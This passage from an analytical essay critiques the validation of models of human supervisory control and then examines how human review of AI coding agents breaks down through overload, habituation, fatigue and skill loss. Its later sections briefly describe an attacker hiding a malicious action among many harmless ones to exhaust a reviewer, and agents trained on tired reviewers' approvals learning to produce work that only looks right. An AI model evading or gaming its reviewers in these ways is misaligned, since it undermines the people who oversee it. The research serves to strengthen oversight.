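Finally, the modeller should switch off one feedback loop at a time, refit the model and see what gets worse. Mass and Senge argue in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables* that a variable's effect on the behaviour of the whole model is a better reason to keep it than a statistical test on a single equation. Clare used this method to remove three modules from an earlier version of CHAS, and the fit to coverage stayed the same after each removal. To test the trust loop, the modeller would hold trust at its starting value and refit the model. If the fit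 to coverage stayed the same but the fit to search tasks became clearly worse, the search-task data would support the trust loop. If neither changed, a designer could use a simpler model without trust.

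## Testing predictions on new people

In the replications, Clare adjusted CHAS after seeing the results, but for a further experiment, Clare made the forecasts first. Clare used the model's output to form five hypotheses about how much of the map operators would search after changes to their training or display. Then 48 new people, mostly MIT students, each flew two 20-minute missions. Their average age was 23, and only five had military experience.

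Each person met a combination of three conditions:

- *Priming*, which means giving people information beforehand to shift their attitude. Sixteen people read favourable comments about the scheduler, 16 read critical ones, and 16 read none.
- *A displayed target*. A line on a graph showed how much of the map earlier users had supposedly covered. Half the participants saw a high line and half a low one.
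- *Delayed information*. In one of the two missions, the graph showed the operator's own coverage two minutes late.

Every two minutes, operators used a small on-screen window to rate, from 1 to 7, how well the system was performing, how well it should be performing, and how much they trusted the scheduler. In the earlier experiments, Clare had to infer all three.

### From a page of quotes to a forecast

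CHAS has no input for having read six complaints about the scheduler, so Clare had to convert them into a change in starting trust. The complaints and the favourable quotes came from users in an earlier experiment, who had also rated their satisfaction with the scheduler's plans. The average rating was 2.82 out of 5. Those who wrote the favourable quotes averaged 3.16 (12% higher), and those who wrote the complaints averaged 2.16 (23% lower). Clare assumed that reading the quotes would shift a newcomer's trust by the same percentages.

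| Group | Assumed change in starting trust | Forecast coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primed to distrust | −23% | 68.6% | 62.9% |
| Not primed | none | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Primed to trust | +12% | 60.3% | 62.4% |

The model predicted that distrustful operators would search better because they create more search tasks. Across all 48 participants, however, priming had no detectable effect on coverage (F(2,41) = 0.016, p = 0.984). The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. It is usually around 1 when groups differ only by chance, so the three groups' average coverage was unusually similar.

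The model predicted that the two primed groups would differ by 8.3 points, but they differed by 0.5. The experiment was large enough for this null result to count against the forecast. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about −6 to +7 points, even if each person's two missions count as a single observation. The predicted difference falls outside that interval.

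The forecast could have failed because the quotes did not change trust as expected, or because trust does not affect coverage as CHAS assumes. The ratings show that the first problem occurred in one group. Before the missions, people who had read praise rated their trust 14% higher than the unprimed group did, close to the assumed 12%. People who had read criticism rated it only 6% lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Scaling the forecast to this smaller drop would put the criticism group about 1.5 points above the unprimed group instead of 5.9, and the experiment was too small to detect a 1.5-point difference. The experiment therefore refutes the forecast of what the quotes would do, but leaves open whether a larger fall in trust would have improved the search.

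A designer needs both steps to work. Crandall and colleagues' forecast for the visual aid was better partly because a separate trial had already measured how many seconds the aid saved. A similar trial here would have taken only a few minutes per person, enough to show them a page of quotes and ask about trust.

Priming most clearly affected mistaken strikes, which CHAS leaves out. In 14 missions, the operator destroyed a friendly target, or destroyed a hostile one before the instructions allowed it. People primed to distrust the scheduler flew 11 of those 14. They also took 61% longer to answer a message in the fifth minute, and 46% longer in the eleventh, than people primed to trust it. Clare thinks they most likely had less attention to spare and missed or misread the instructions. The difference in mistaken strikes was statistically significant (p = 0.001), though the test treats a person's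 two missions as independent, and Clare compared the groups on many other outcomes. Even so, a designer who relied on the model would have trained operators to distrust the scheduler, with no measurable gain in coverage and perhaps more mistaken strikes.

### The 18 gamers

The forecast was more accurate among the 18 participants who played video games at least once a week. Gamers primed to distrust the scheduler covered 66.0% of the map on average, and gamers primed to trust it covered 59.6%. The 6.4-point gap is close to the forecast of 8.3 points but only marginally significant (p = 0.086).

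The distrustful gamers' behaviour also fitted the theory. They reported less trust, replanned more often, created more search tasks and spent less time on each new schedule, although this last difference was marginal. High performers in the original experiment had done the same. This is better evidence than the coverage figures alone, because several linked variables in the model differed in the expected direction.

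But the comparison involves only 11 people, five primed to distrust and six primed to trust. The p-value comes from treating their 22 missions as independent, although someone who searches well in one mission will probably search well in the next. On that generous assumption, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly −1 to +14 points. If each person is treated as one data point, it is about −6 to +18. The data are compatible with the forecast, with no effect, and with an effect twice the forecast.

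Clare also chose the subgroup after the experiment. Gamers were a reasonable group to examine because they were less busy than other operators and, by chance, more of them were in the group with the low target line. But none of the five hypotheses was about them, and Clare also looked for links with television viewing, military service and other characteristics. If priming had no effect on anyone and a researcher checked five separate subgroups, the chance of finding at least one gap this convincing in the forecast direction would be about 20%.

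If priming helped gamers and made no difference overall, it must have had the opposite effect on the other 30 participants. The published figures imply that those participants averaged about 61.5% when primed to distrust and 64.1% when primed to trust. This 2.6-point gap is in the wrong direction and small enough to be due to chance, but the gamers' gap might be due to chance too.

Clare suggests that gamers tend to trust automation too much, so a warning corrects this, and that they have the spare capacity and experience to act on the warning. Gamers started with higher trust than the others. However, 15 of the non-gamers also started with high trust, and they created search tasks at about the same rate as the four who started with low trust. In CHAS, trust governs this rate for everybody. A comparison with only four people can't disprove that assumption, but it doesn't support applying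 it to most of the participants.

A subgroup result like this one can justify a new experiment. The researcher would recruit only gamers, state the forecast in advance and test it before analysing anything else. If the spread were the same as here, an experiment with about 30 gamers in each primed group, flying one mission each, would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6.4 points.

### Why the thesis calls it validation

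The abstract of the thesis states that "the quantitative predictions of the CHAS model were validated" and cites the result for gamers. It omits the finding, reported in the chapter on the experiment, that priming made no difference to coverage across all participants. That chapter also calls the restriction to gamers a major caveat.

Clare's reasons for the verdict include that all three forecasts fell within one standard error of the gamers' results, and that separating gamers from the rest removed some of the variation between people that could have hidden an effect. The standard-error criterion is easier to meet with small groups, which have larger standard errors. If each gamer counts once, the standard error could be as high as 3.8 points for both primed groups, and a forecast of 62.7% for both would also have passed.

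The ratings during the missions supply a further reason. Operators expected more of the system than they thought it was delivering. The gap between the two ratings grew to about 10% while trust declined, as we would expect if disappointment lowers trust. Clare also compared the 17 missions with the best coverage to the 15 with the worst. Trust stayed fairly low and steady in the best missions, but in the worst it started higher and fell too late to help.

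These ratings improve on the original experiment's satisfaction scores. They support the idea that expectations matter and change, but they fit the numbers in CHAS less well. In the version fitted to the average of the original missions, expectations start so high that the gap begins wide and narrows, whereas in the ratings it widened. The comparison of good and bad missions also cannot show whether losing trust made missions go badly, since an operator whose search is going badly has a reason to lose trust.

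Clare also says that no model can be truly validated and that the tests "built confidence" in this one. The abstract claims more than the evidence supports. One forecast matched a small subgroup that Clare picked out afterwards, but it failed for the participants as a whole.

### Displayed targets

The low target line ended at 53.2% of the map and the high one at 76.6%, the averages for low and high performers in the original experiment. Clare expected the high line to raise operators' expectations, which would make them dissatisfied with the scheduler and lead them to intervene more. The model forecast 67.5% coverage with the high line and 62.7% with the low one. Actual coverage was 63.2% and 62.8%, respectively.

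The size of the assumed effect came from fitted settings. Starting expectations were 4.0 cells per second in the version of CHAS fitted to low performers and 6.25 in the version for high performers, a difference of 56%. Clare applied that percentage to the version for all missions, where the starting value was 9.8. The simulated operator with the high line therefore began by expecting about 15 cells per second, although the vehicles could never exceed 5 and no line on a graph could have led a real operator to expect so much.

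Real operators reacted in a way the model could not represent. People who saw the high line rated the system's performance lower, as intended, but they also lowered their expectations. They were 30% less confident about their own performance. In written comments, 79% of them mentioned pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of those who saw the low line. One stopped looking at the graph because their line was always below the target. In CHAS, a disappointed operator works harder unless overloaded. Some people did try to work harder, but others decided that they could not control the result.

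Clare then reran the model with expectations raised by 13% instead of 56%, and the new figures fell within one standard error of the experimental results. A rerun like this can test a model, because a model may give the wrong coverage even with the right expectations. But it isn't a forecast, because nobody could have known how the participants would react before the experiment. A designer who has to run the experiment to get the inputs will already have the results the model is meant to predict.

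This rerun is also a weak test. The 13% was the relative difference in the gap between expected and perceived performance, which averaged 7.6% with the high line and 6.7% with the low one. Expectations themselves were about 6% lower with the high line. Under the formula CHAS uses for the gap, a rise of only 1% in expectations would produce that difference, while a 13% rise would take the gap to about 17%. The match improved mainly because a smaller change in the input gives a smaller change in coverage, and the observed change in coverage was close to zero.

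### Delayed information

To predict the effect of delaying the graph, Clare assumed that operators would take 10 seconds to notice a change in the search rate without the delay and 130 seconds with it. The model gave 66.1% coverage without the delay and 63.1% with it. Clare warned in advance that a difference this small would probably not be statistically significant.

Observed coverage was 60.8% without the delay and 65.1% with it, a difference of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. Clare reports that the difference was not significant (p = 0.486), but this p-value may be misleading. The analysis adjusted for each person's score on a questionnaire about how they monitor their own thinking, and let the effect of the delay vary with that score. Unless the analyst first subtracts the average score from each person's score, such a test estimates the effect for someone who scored zero, and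 the actual scores ranged from 141 to 229. A rough calculation from the published averages, which treats a person's two missions as unrelated, puts the difference at about 2.5 standard errors, which would be significant, but confirming this would require the scores for each mission.

Other results suggest that the delay changed what operators attended to. With the delay, they tracked known targets 85.8% of the time instead of 90.0%, and they correctly reclassified 53% of unidentified targets instead of 71%. They may have searched more and given less attention to other duties, although Clare found no difference in how often they intervened. The delay was also weaker than the model assumed, because the map showed which areas the vehicles had searched recently, and most operators left that display on throughout.

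Taken together, the forecasts compare poorly with the simplest possible alternative, which is to predict that none of the three changes will affect coverage.

| Comparison | Forecast difference (points) | Observed difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Primed to distrust, compared with primed to trust | +8.3 | +0.5 |
| High target line, compared with low | +4.8 | +0.4 |
| Immediate graph, compared with delayed | +3.0 | −4.3 |

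The prediction of no effect was closer than CHAS's prediction every time. CHAS did forecast the unprimed group's coverage to within a percentage point, but the average from the original missions, 61.7%, was only two points off and needed no model. The comparison is slightly unfair to CHAS because Clare forecast each change separately, whereas every participant experienced all three at once. A fairer test would run the model for each of the 12 combinations and compare its forecasts with the results from the eight people in each.

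### What PAL has forecast

Gao used the three hypotheses described earlier to assess how well PAL replicates data and how well it predicts. None of them is about a remedy for lost attention.

Designers would most like forecasts about remedies, such as alerts that draw the operator's attention back to the screen or a ban on phones and other distractions. Gao concludes that developing such remedies needs further research. Any figure PAL gives for a remedy is only a simulation result until someone tests it on operators.

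The simplified attention equation used earlier, in which attention drifts from 90% towards 40%, shows why that trial matters. If an alert every half hour restores attention to 90%, it never falls below 70%. If banning phones instead makes attention drift towards 60%, it is just above 60% after four hours, so the alerts look better. But if operators grow used to the alerts and each one adds only five points, attention ends up moving between about 48% and 53%, and the ban looks better. An experiment without alerts can't show which assumption about alerts is right, however well the model fits the results.

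A useful test would need participants whose attention drifts, unlike most of Mkrtchyan's. Researchers would randomly assign them to alerts, a ban on distractions, both or neither, and compare the results with numerical predictions the modeller had already published.

### Rare failures of automation

CHAS forecasts ordinary performance, but the most important predictions for human oversight are about what happens when reliable automation fails. Researchers in aviation and space describe the problem with the *lumberjack analogy*, in which a taller tree falls harder. As automation does more of a job, routine performance improves, but people tend to do worse when the automation fails. They check less because failures are rare, they lose track of what the system is doing because they take little part in it, and over time they lose the skill to take over. In this research, a *black swan* is a failure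 that the operator does not expect at all.

Automation does more of a job, or has a higher *degree of automation*, when it takes over later stages of the work or does more within a stage. The stages are gathering information, diagnosing the situation, choosing an action and carrying it out. A medical program that estimates the chance of a disease leaves the decision to the doctor, while one that recommends surgery also compares the risks of operating with those of waiting.

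Three software tools developed with NASA funding turn these ideas into predictions. All of them draw on a model of whether someone will notice a change on a screen. People are less likely to notice a change if it is faint, unexpected or far from where they are looking, or if they are busy.

The Automation Design Advisor Tool rates the flight management systems that airline pilots program. Five people used it to rate three designs. An older commercial system with known problems scored lowest, a newer version scored higher, and a design by human factors specialists scored highest, as experts had expected. The tool therefore reproduced expert opinion, which is useful to a designer who has no expert to ask, but this doesn't show that pilots make fewer mistakes with the top-rated design.

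MIDAS-FAST predicts how people respond when the automatic control of a robotic arm fails. In an experiment, 36 trained participants moved a simulated arm by hand, with a display of the recommended path, or under automatic control. More automation improved routine work but worsened the response to failures, consistent with the lumberjack analogy. The model's predictions of the response to failure had a correlation of 0.97 with the results, but across only three conditions. With three points, unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 16% of the time.

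S-PRINT was built for long space missions, on which tired astronauts may suddenly have to deal with a fault. Participants guided the arm while monitoring a simulated system that controlled the air in a cabin. An automated aid normally diagnosed faults in that system and explained how to repair them, but at the end of the experiment it unexpectedly failed to appear. The model simulated how long people would take with and without the aid, at two levels of workload. Its predictions correlated with people's average times at 0.99 for detecting a fault and 0.88 for repairing it. With only four conditions, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 1% of the time for detection and 12% for repair, so the evidence on detection is much stronger.

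As with R² for CHAS, a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted times were right. Suppose a model predicts that people using four designs will detect a fault after 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds, and they actually take 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds on average. The correlation is perfect, but a designer who needs every fault caught within a minute would approve all four designs, although only two have average times within the limit. Predictions like these are more useful for ranking designs than for deciding whether any of them is safe.

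Black swans are hard to study because a researcher can surprise each participant only once. After the first failure, the person knows that the automation can fail and watches it differently. An experiment with 36 people therefore yields at most 36 surprised responses, however many hours each person spends in the simulator. That may be enough to estimate an average response time, but not to learn much about the slowest 1% of operators.

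### When several teams predict the same events

Modellers usually evaluate their own models, as Clare and Gao did. NASA's human performance modelling project, which ran in the early 2000s, instead gave five teams the same problems. One was to explain why airline crews in a simulator took wrong turns while taxiing at Chicago's O'Hare airport. Another was to model how pilots would use a computer-generated view of the terrain during an approach. One team attributed the wrong turns to pilots forgetting parts of their taxi instructions, and another to the shortcuts pilots used to make decisions when they had little time. Both explanations are plausible, but the first suggests showing pilots a written route on a screen, while the second suggests giving them instructions earlier. Because the teams had information about the crews' errors before they built their models, the taxiing problem was more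 a comparison of explanations than a test of predictions.

The International HRA Empirical Study was a stricter test. HRA stands for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make errors. Teams of analysts predicted how licensed nuclear operators would handle simulated accidents at the Halden research facility in Norway, without seeing the results. Independent assessors then compared the predictions with what the crews did. The analysts' methods included SPAR-H, which Chu built into the nuclear plant simulation described earlier.

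The analysts predicted the probability of failure, as well as which actions would be hardest and why. Scoring the explanations matters because an analyst can reach the right probability for the wrong reason. For example, an analyst might correctly estimate that 10% of crews will fail but attribute the failures to confusing alarms, when the real difficulty is that the procedure takes too long. Redesigning the alarms would then not reduce the failures.

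Predicted probabilities are hard to score in such a study because there are so few crews, only 14 in one set of scenarios. If none of 14 crews fails at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, so the assessors couldn't tell whether a prediction of 10% or 0.1% was more accurate. They could check more reliably whether the analysts had ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty. The analysts' estimates for the same task often differed widely.

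Some of the disagreement came from the analysts rather than the methods. In a follow-up study in the United States, several teams applied the same method to the same events but reached different estimates, partly because they disagreed about what the crew would find difficult. The same could happen with a model like CHAS. Two modellers using identical software would make different forecasts if one assumed that a page of critical quotes lowers trust by 23% and the other assumed 6%. To measure how much of a forecast comes from the model and how much from the person using it, researchers would have to give several modellers the same design change and withhold the results until all of them had submitted their forecasts.

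## Using a model to look for failures of human oversight

A model too inaccurate to forecast performance may still help a designer identify ways supervision could fail. This use is tempting for AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out by running commands or editing files. People often supervise agents by approving or rejecting their proposed actions, but there is little evidence yet on how well this works.

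The modeller has to choose which kind of oversight failure to simulate, because "oversight fails" is too vague. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and machine judgment so that the two do better together than either would alone. A reviewer might manage the first of these but not the second.

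### From a worry to a loop

The modeller names the failure, proposes a feedback loop that could produce it, picks a variable that would reveal it and decides which conditions to vary.

| Failure | Loop that could produce it | Variable that would reveal it | Conditions to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Hurried reviewers give vague corrections, the agent redoes the work, and there is more to review | Age of the oldest unreviewed request | Number of agents, rate of requests |
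| Approval without reading | Reviewers find fewer faults, trust the agent more and spend less time on each request | Share of deliberately planted faults caught | Fault rate, how soon missed faults come to light |
| Late takeover | Operators who watch less understand less, so stepping in takes more effort and they do it less | Time from the first sign of trouble to the right action | Time since the last takeover, how gradually the fault develops |
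| Lost skill | People practise less as the machine does more, then need the machine more | Detection with the machine's help switched off | Hours of practice, length of an outage |

All four loops are reinforcing. The first comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which reports interviews with 17 developers. When developers asked a coding agent to fix one thing, it sometimes changed others, so they felt they had to review everything again, and each correction added a full review to their workload.

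Some simulated conditions, such as workload and danger, need to vary together. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine technician who watches for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand nodes. The technician is busiest when the boat is shallow, manoeuvring and surrounded by other vessels, which is also when an intrusion would do the most damage. A simulation that drew workload and danger independently would seldom produce that combination. The paper is a proposal and has no data on how well technicians review alerts.

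### An illustration: one reviewer, twice the requests

In this example, which uses invented numbers, one person approves or rejects an agent's requests. Forty arrive each hour and the reviewer spends 60 seconds on each, so utilisation is 40 × 60 / 3,600 ≈ 67%. The organisation then doubles the agent's work to 80 requests an hour. At 70% utilisation, the reviewer can spend only 0.7 × 3,600 / 80 = 31.5 seconds on each.

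Suppose 2% of requests are faulty, a reviewer who spends t seconds on a faulty request has a 1 − exp(−t/20) chance of detecting the fault, and the reviewer never rejects a sound request. The last row shows a reviewer who has come to trust the agent and spends 10 seconds on each request.

| Seconds per request | Requests per hour | Utilisation | Faults caught per 1,000 requests | Faults missed per 1,000 requests | Requests approved |
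|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 67% | 19 | 1 | 98.1% |
| 31.5 | 80 | 70% | 16 | 4 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 80 | 22% | 8 | 12 | 99.2% |

Missed faults rise from 1 to 12, but the figures a manager is likely to see don't show the problem. Caught faults fall from 19 to 8, which makes the agent look more reliable. The approval rate rises by only one point, and in the last row the reviewer seems to have plenty of spare time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents outpace their reviewers, and warns that this can begin long before any failure is visible.

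The reviewer sees the same misleading figures, which can turn the trust loop from balancing to reinforcing. In CHAS, an operator who saw on the map that the search was slow lost trust and intervened more, which sped up the search. Here, a reviewer who spends less time reviewing finds fewer faults, concludes that the agent is reliable and spends even less time.

A reinforcing loop doesn't always run away. Suppose the workload returns to 40 requests an hour after a busy spell, and the reviewer adjusts the time per request every week by this rule:

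next week's time = 60 × (faults caught per 1,000 this week / 19)ⁿ

With n = 1, halving the number of faults caught halves the time. With n = 2, it cuts the time to a quarter.

| Week | n = 1, starting at 8 seconds | n = 2, starting at 12 seconds | n = 2, starting at 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 41 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | 59 | 27 | 3 |
| 6 | 60 | 47 | under 1 |

With n = 1, the reviewer recovers from any starting point above zero. With n = 2, there is a tipping point at about 9.5 seconds, and review collapses if it starts below that, even though the workload is back to normal. The designer would therefore need to know how strongly reviewers react to finding fewer faults, and the usual records don't show this.

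The result also depends on whether missed faults are discovered, and how soon. If half of them were discovered within the week and the reviewer took them into account, the reviewer in the last column would be back to about 60 seconds in three weeks. Prompt reports of missed faults weaken the harmful loop because careless review no longer makes the agent look so good.

Planting known faults would let an organisation measure detection directly. With 50 planted faults per estimate, the standard error would be 6 or 7 percentage points, so a fall in detection from 79% (at 31.5 seconds) to 39% (at 10 seconds) would be easy to see.

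### Simulated reviewers who tire

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models fatigue instead of trust. A guard program scores each action a coding agent proposes and sends those above a risk threshold to a person. The chance that the person correctly stops a dangerous action is

reliability = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C)],

where l is the number of requests reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two points less reliable with each one. From the 65th onward, the reviewer stops only 20% of dangerous actions.

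Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, having labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or a block.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, reviewing all the actions was worse than reviewing about two-thirds of them. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people.

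The result also depends on the order of review. In Turan's equation, an extra request can't affect the requests the person has already reviewed, so sending more does harm only when low-risk actions tire the reviewer before riskier ones arrive. If the person could review the actions from highest risk score to lowest, reviewing everything would never be worse than reviewing some, because even an exhausted reviewer stops a fifth of the dangerous ones. If the agent can wait, a designer could therefore consider batching and sorting requests before deciding to send fewer.

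Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to earlier work, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which uses a different curve. Its simulated person improves during a warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve, with no recovery until the next session. Too few requests could therefore also be a problem, because the reviewer might never warm up. In both models, what the reviewer finds has no effect on how carefully they look, so neither could produce the trust loop in the illustration.

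*From challenges to opportunities* (Ðula, Berberena and colleagues, 2024) presents a system dynamics model of office workers who use automated agents, with seven loops linking workload, effort, trust and emotional response. In some simulations, a less efficient agent led to better results than a more efficient one because trust limited how much workers used the more efficient agent. But performance in the model is the rate at which workers complete tasks, so a worker who approved everything unread would perform very well and come to trust the agent more. The model would need changes before it could be used to study missed errors.

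### What people do when they review agents' work

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that human users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and presents this as a sign that review can become habitual. The figure alone is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer in the illustration would approve 98%.

A better measure is how many dangerous commands people stop. According to Hyrax's *Claude Code auto mode default August 14*, testers in Anthropic's study caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that its classifier could replace manual approval, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large.

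The decline looks like the fatigue that Turan assumed, but Turan's fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas the real testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands near the start. If they had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have caught roughly 17% overall instead of 13.6%, so rest breaks alone would have helped little.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual prompts with little attention. That may be right, but plans may also need changing more often than routine commands do.

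In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined how people's reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents shifted over months. They followed 400 people who had each done at least ten such reviews, for a total of 11,429. Between the first and second halves of each person's history, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

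Both the loop in the illustration and improvements in the agents would produce this pattern. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. They argue that the fall in comments suggests declining effort, but better code also needs fewer comments. They also report that approval was more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the calendar date. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate in histories with a median of 17 reviews.

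In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python each did six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers had planted a defect in the agent's code, so they knew where the faults were. The supplied tests did not reveal these defects, and participants fixed 28 of 71. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
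|---|---|
| All tasks with a hidden defect | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two without a targeted check.)

Nearly all participants did some checking, but many reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. A detection curve based only on time would miss most of these differences in how people checked. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that gap may be time spent making the repair, so it doesn't show how many more defects people would catch if they had longer.

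The experiment also gives some support to the trust loop. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. But the second figure comes from six people, and the overall success rate was almost the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

Reviewers are poor judges of their own performance. When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. This casts doubt on surveys such as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. In the same survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, but the true share may be higher.

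People don't always supervise less as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic usage data in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more autonomy. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted more often. Some people may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. A model in which attention can only decay would represent that change as a loss of oversight, even if watching this way catches more errors.

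### Skill loss over months and years

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" because repeated approvals wear down attention and long use of AI erodes the skills reviewers need to catch its mistakes. They base this argument on earlier research, not a new experiment. However, Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that reviewing with feedback may build skill, even if reviewing without it does not. Between the two rounds of tasks, participants saw how their first solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of that rise.

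Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model the slower loss as a stock:

K(t+1) = qK(t) + u(t),

where K is the ability to detect errors unaided, q is the share that survives each period, and u is what practice and training add. They have not fitted the model to data, and the length of a period is hypothetical. It therefore can't tell an organisation whether its reviewers' skills will last six months or six years.

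The model measures detection with an index from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The index prevents someone who rejects everything from looking skilled. If a person and an automated checker have independent evidence, the squares of their indices add up. A person who catches 50% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of sound work has a d′ of 1.645, whose square is 2.71. Adding a checker with a square of 6.25 gives 8.96, so together they have a d′ of 2.99 and catch 91%.

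Gan and Gan then let an organisation choose how much practice and training to pay for, assuming that it bears the full cost of missed errors. A better checker leaves fewer errors for people to catch, so the organisation invests less in their skill. The table shows how many errors the organisation catches after each of three different checkers has worked for a long time and then failed.

| Checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
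|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker is in the worst position when that checker fails, even though nobody has been careless. A quick remedy is to have reviewers flag more work as suspicious. Allowing them to flag 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises detection at the moment of failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

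Retraining people after a failure can come too late. If skill falls by 10% each period and new training takes four periods to take effect, an organisation that needs one unit of skill throughout must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.37 units.

There is evidence that people perform worse without automation after getting used to it. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI detection and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in effort or the mix of patients could have contributed to the drop. Gan and Gan say no existing evidence isolates how a change in practice alters later detection, which is what the model needs.

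To estimate q, researchers must test the same people repeatedly and record how much they practise. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would estimate the squared index for the intermediate organisation with a standard error of about 0.8, more than twice the loss expected in one period. Researchers would therefore have to pool results from many reviewers or wait longer between tests. Regular testing is possible, since US nuclear regulation already requires it. To keep an active licence, a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and every licensed operator takes an operating test each year.

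### What these models leave out about AI agents

Most of the models treat faults as separate events, but an AI agent can repeat one wrong assumption across many requests. In the illustration, the 20 faults per 1,000 requests might all come from one misunderstanding, which the reviewer recognises either every time or never. At 31.5 seconds per request, the average is still 4 missed faults, but that now means about a one-in-five chance of missing all 20. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two agents the same prompt and had more confidence when they agreed, which is sensible only if the agents tend to make different errors.

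Agents may also change in response to review. Mitchell and colleagues warn that weak oversight could feed back into training. If developers train agents on what reviewers approved, tired reviewers could teach them to produce work that looks right, whether or not it is. In the illustration, if faults took twice as long to spot, the detection curve would become 1 − exp(−t/40), and even a reviewer who spent 60 seconds on each request would miss 4.5 per 1,000 instead of 1, an increase that would not show up in a model using a curve fitted to last year's agent.

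Turan simulates a deliberate version, in which an attacker hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attack with 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When the guard sent 26%, attacks began to work only with about 100 harmless actions. But the simulated attacker follows a fixed plan and doesn't learn from failed attempts.

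Some work is beyond the reviewer's ability to judge, although the curve in the illustration implies that anyone will find any fault given enough time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that self-described beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who trusted the agent where they themselves lacked knowledge, such as with an unfamiliar library. If a reviewer can recognise only 40% of fault types, unlimited time still leaves 12 missed faults per 1,000, the same number as an expert's 10-second glance. A lighter workload would give the expert time to find more faults, but it would not help the reviewer who lacks the knowledge, so that work needs a different reviewer.

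A reviewer who judges each request correctly may still let a forbidden action through, because several permitted actions can add up to one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four displays. Two showed the same facts, one in chronological order and the other organised around the cumulative consequences. To simulate that difference, a model would need to represent what the reviewer remembers of earlier requests.

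The worst harms may be too rare to fit a model to. If one request in 100,000 is catastrophic, a reviewer who handles 80 requests an hour for 1,600 hours a year will see about one catastrophic request a year. Gan and Gan suggest planting errors when natural ones are too rare, but this measures only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Simulations can also make emergencies too common. Klößner and colleagues trained their drone interface on scenarios that packed several critical situations close together. This gives the interface more examples to learn from, but it doesn't test what happens after a month in which nothing goes wrong.

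### Is a model useful if its numbers are invented?

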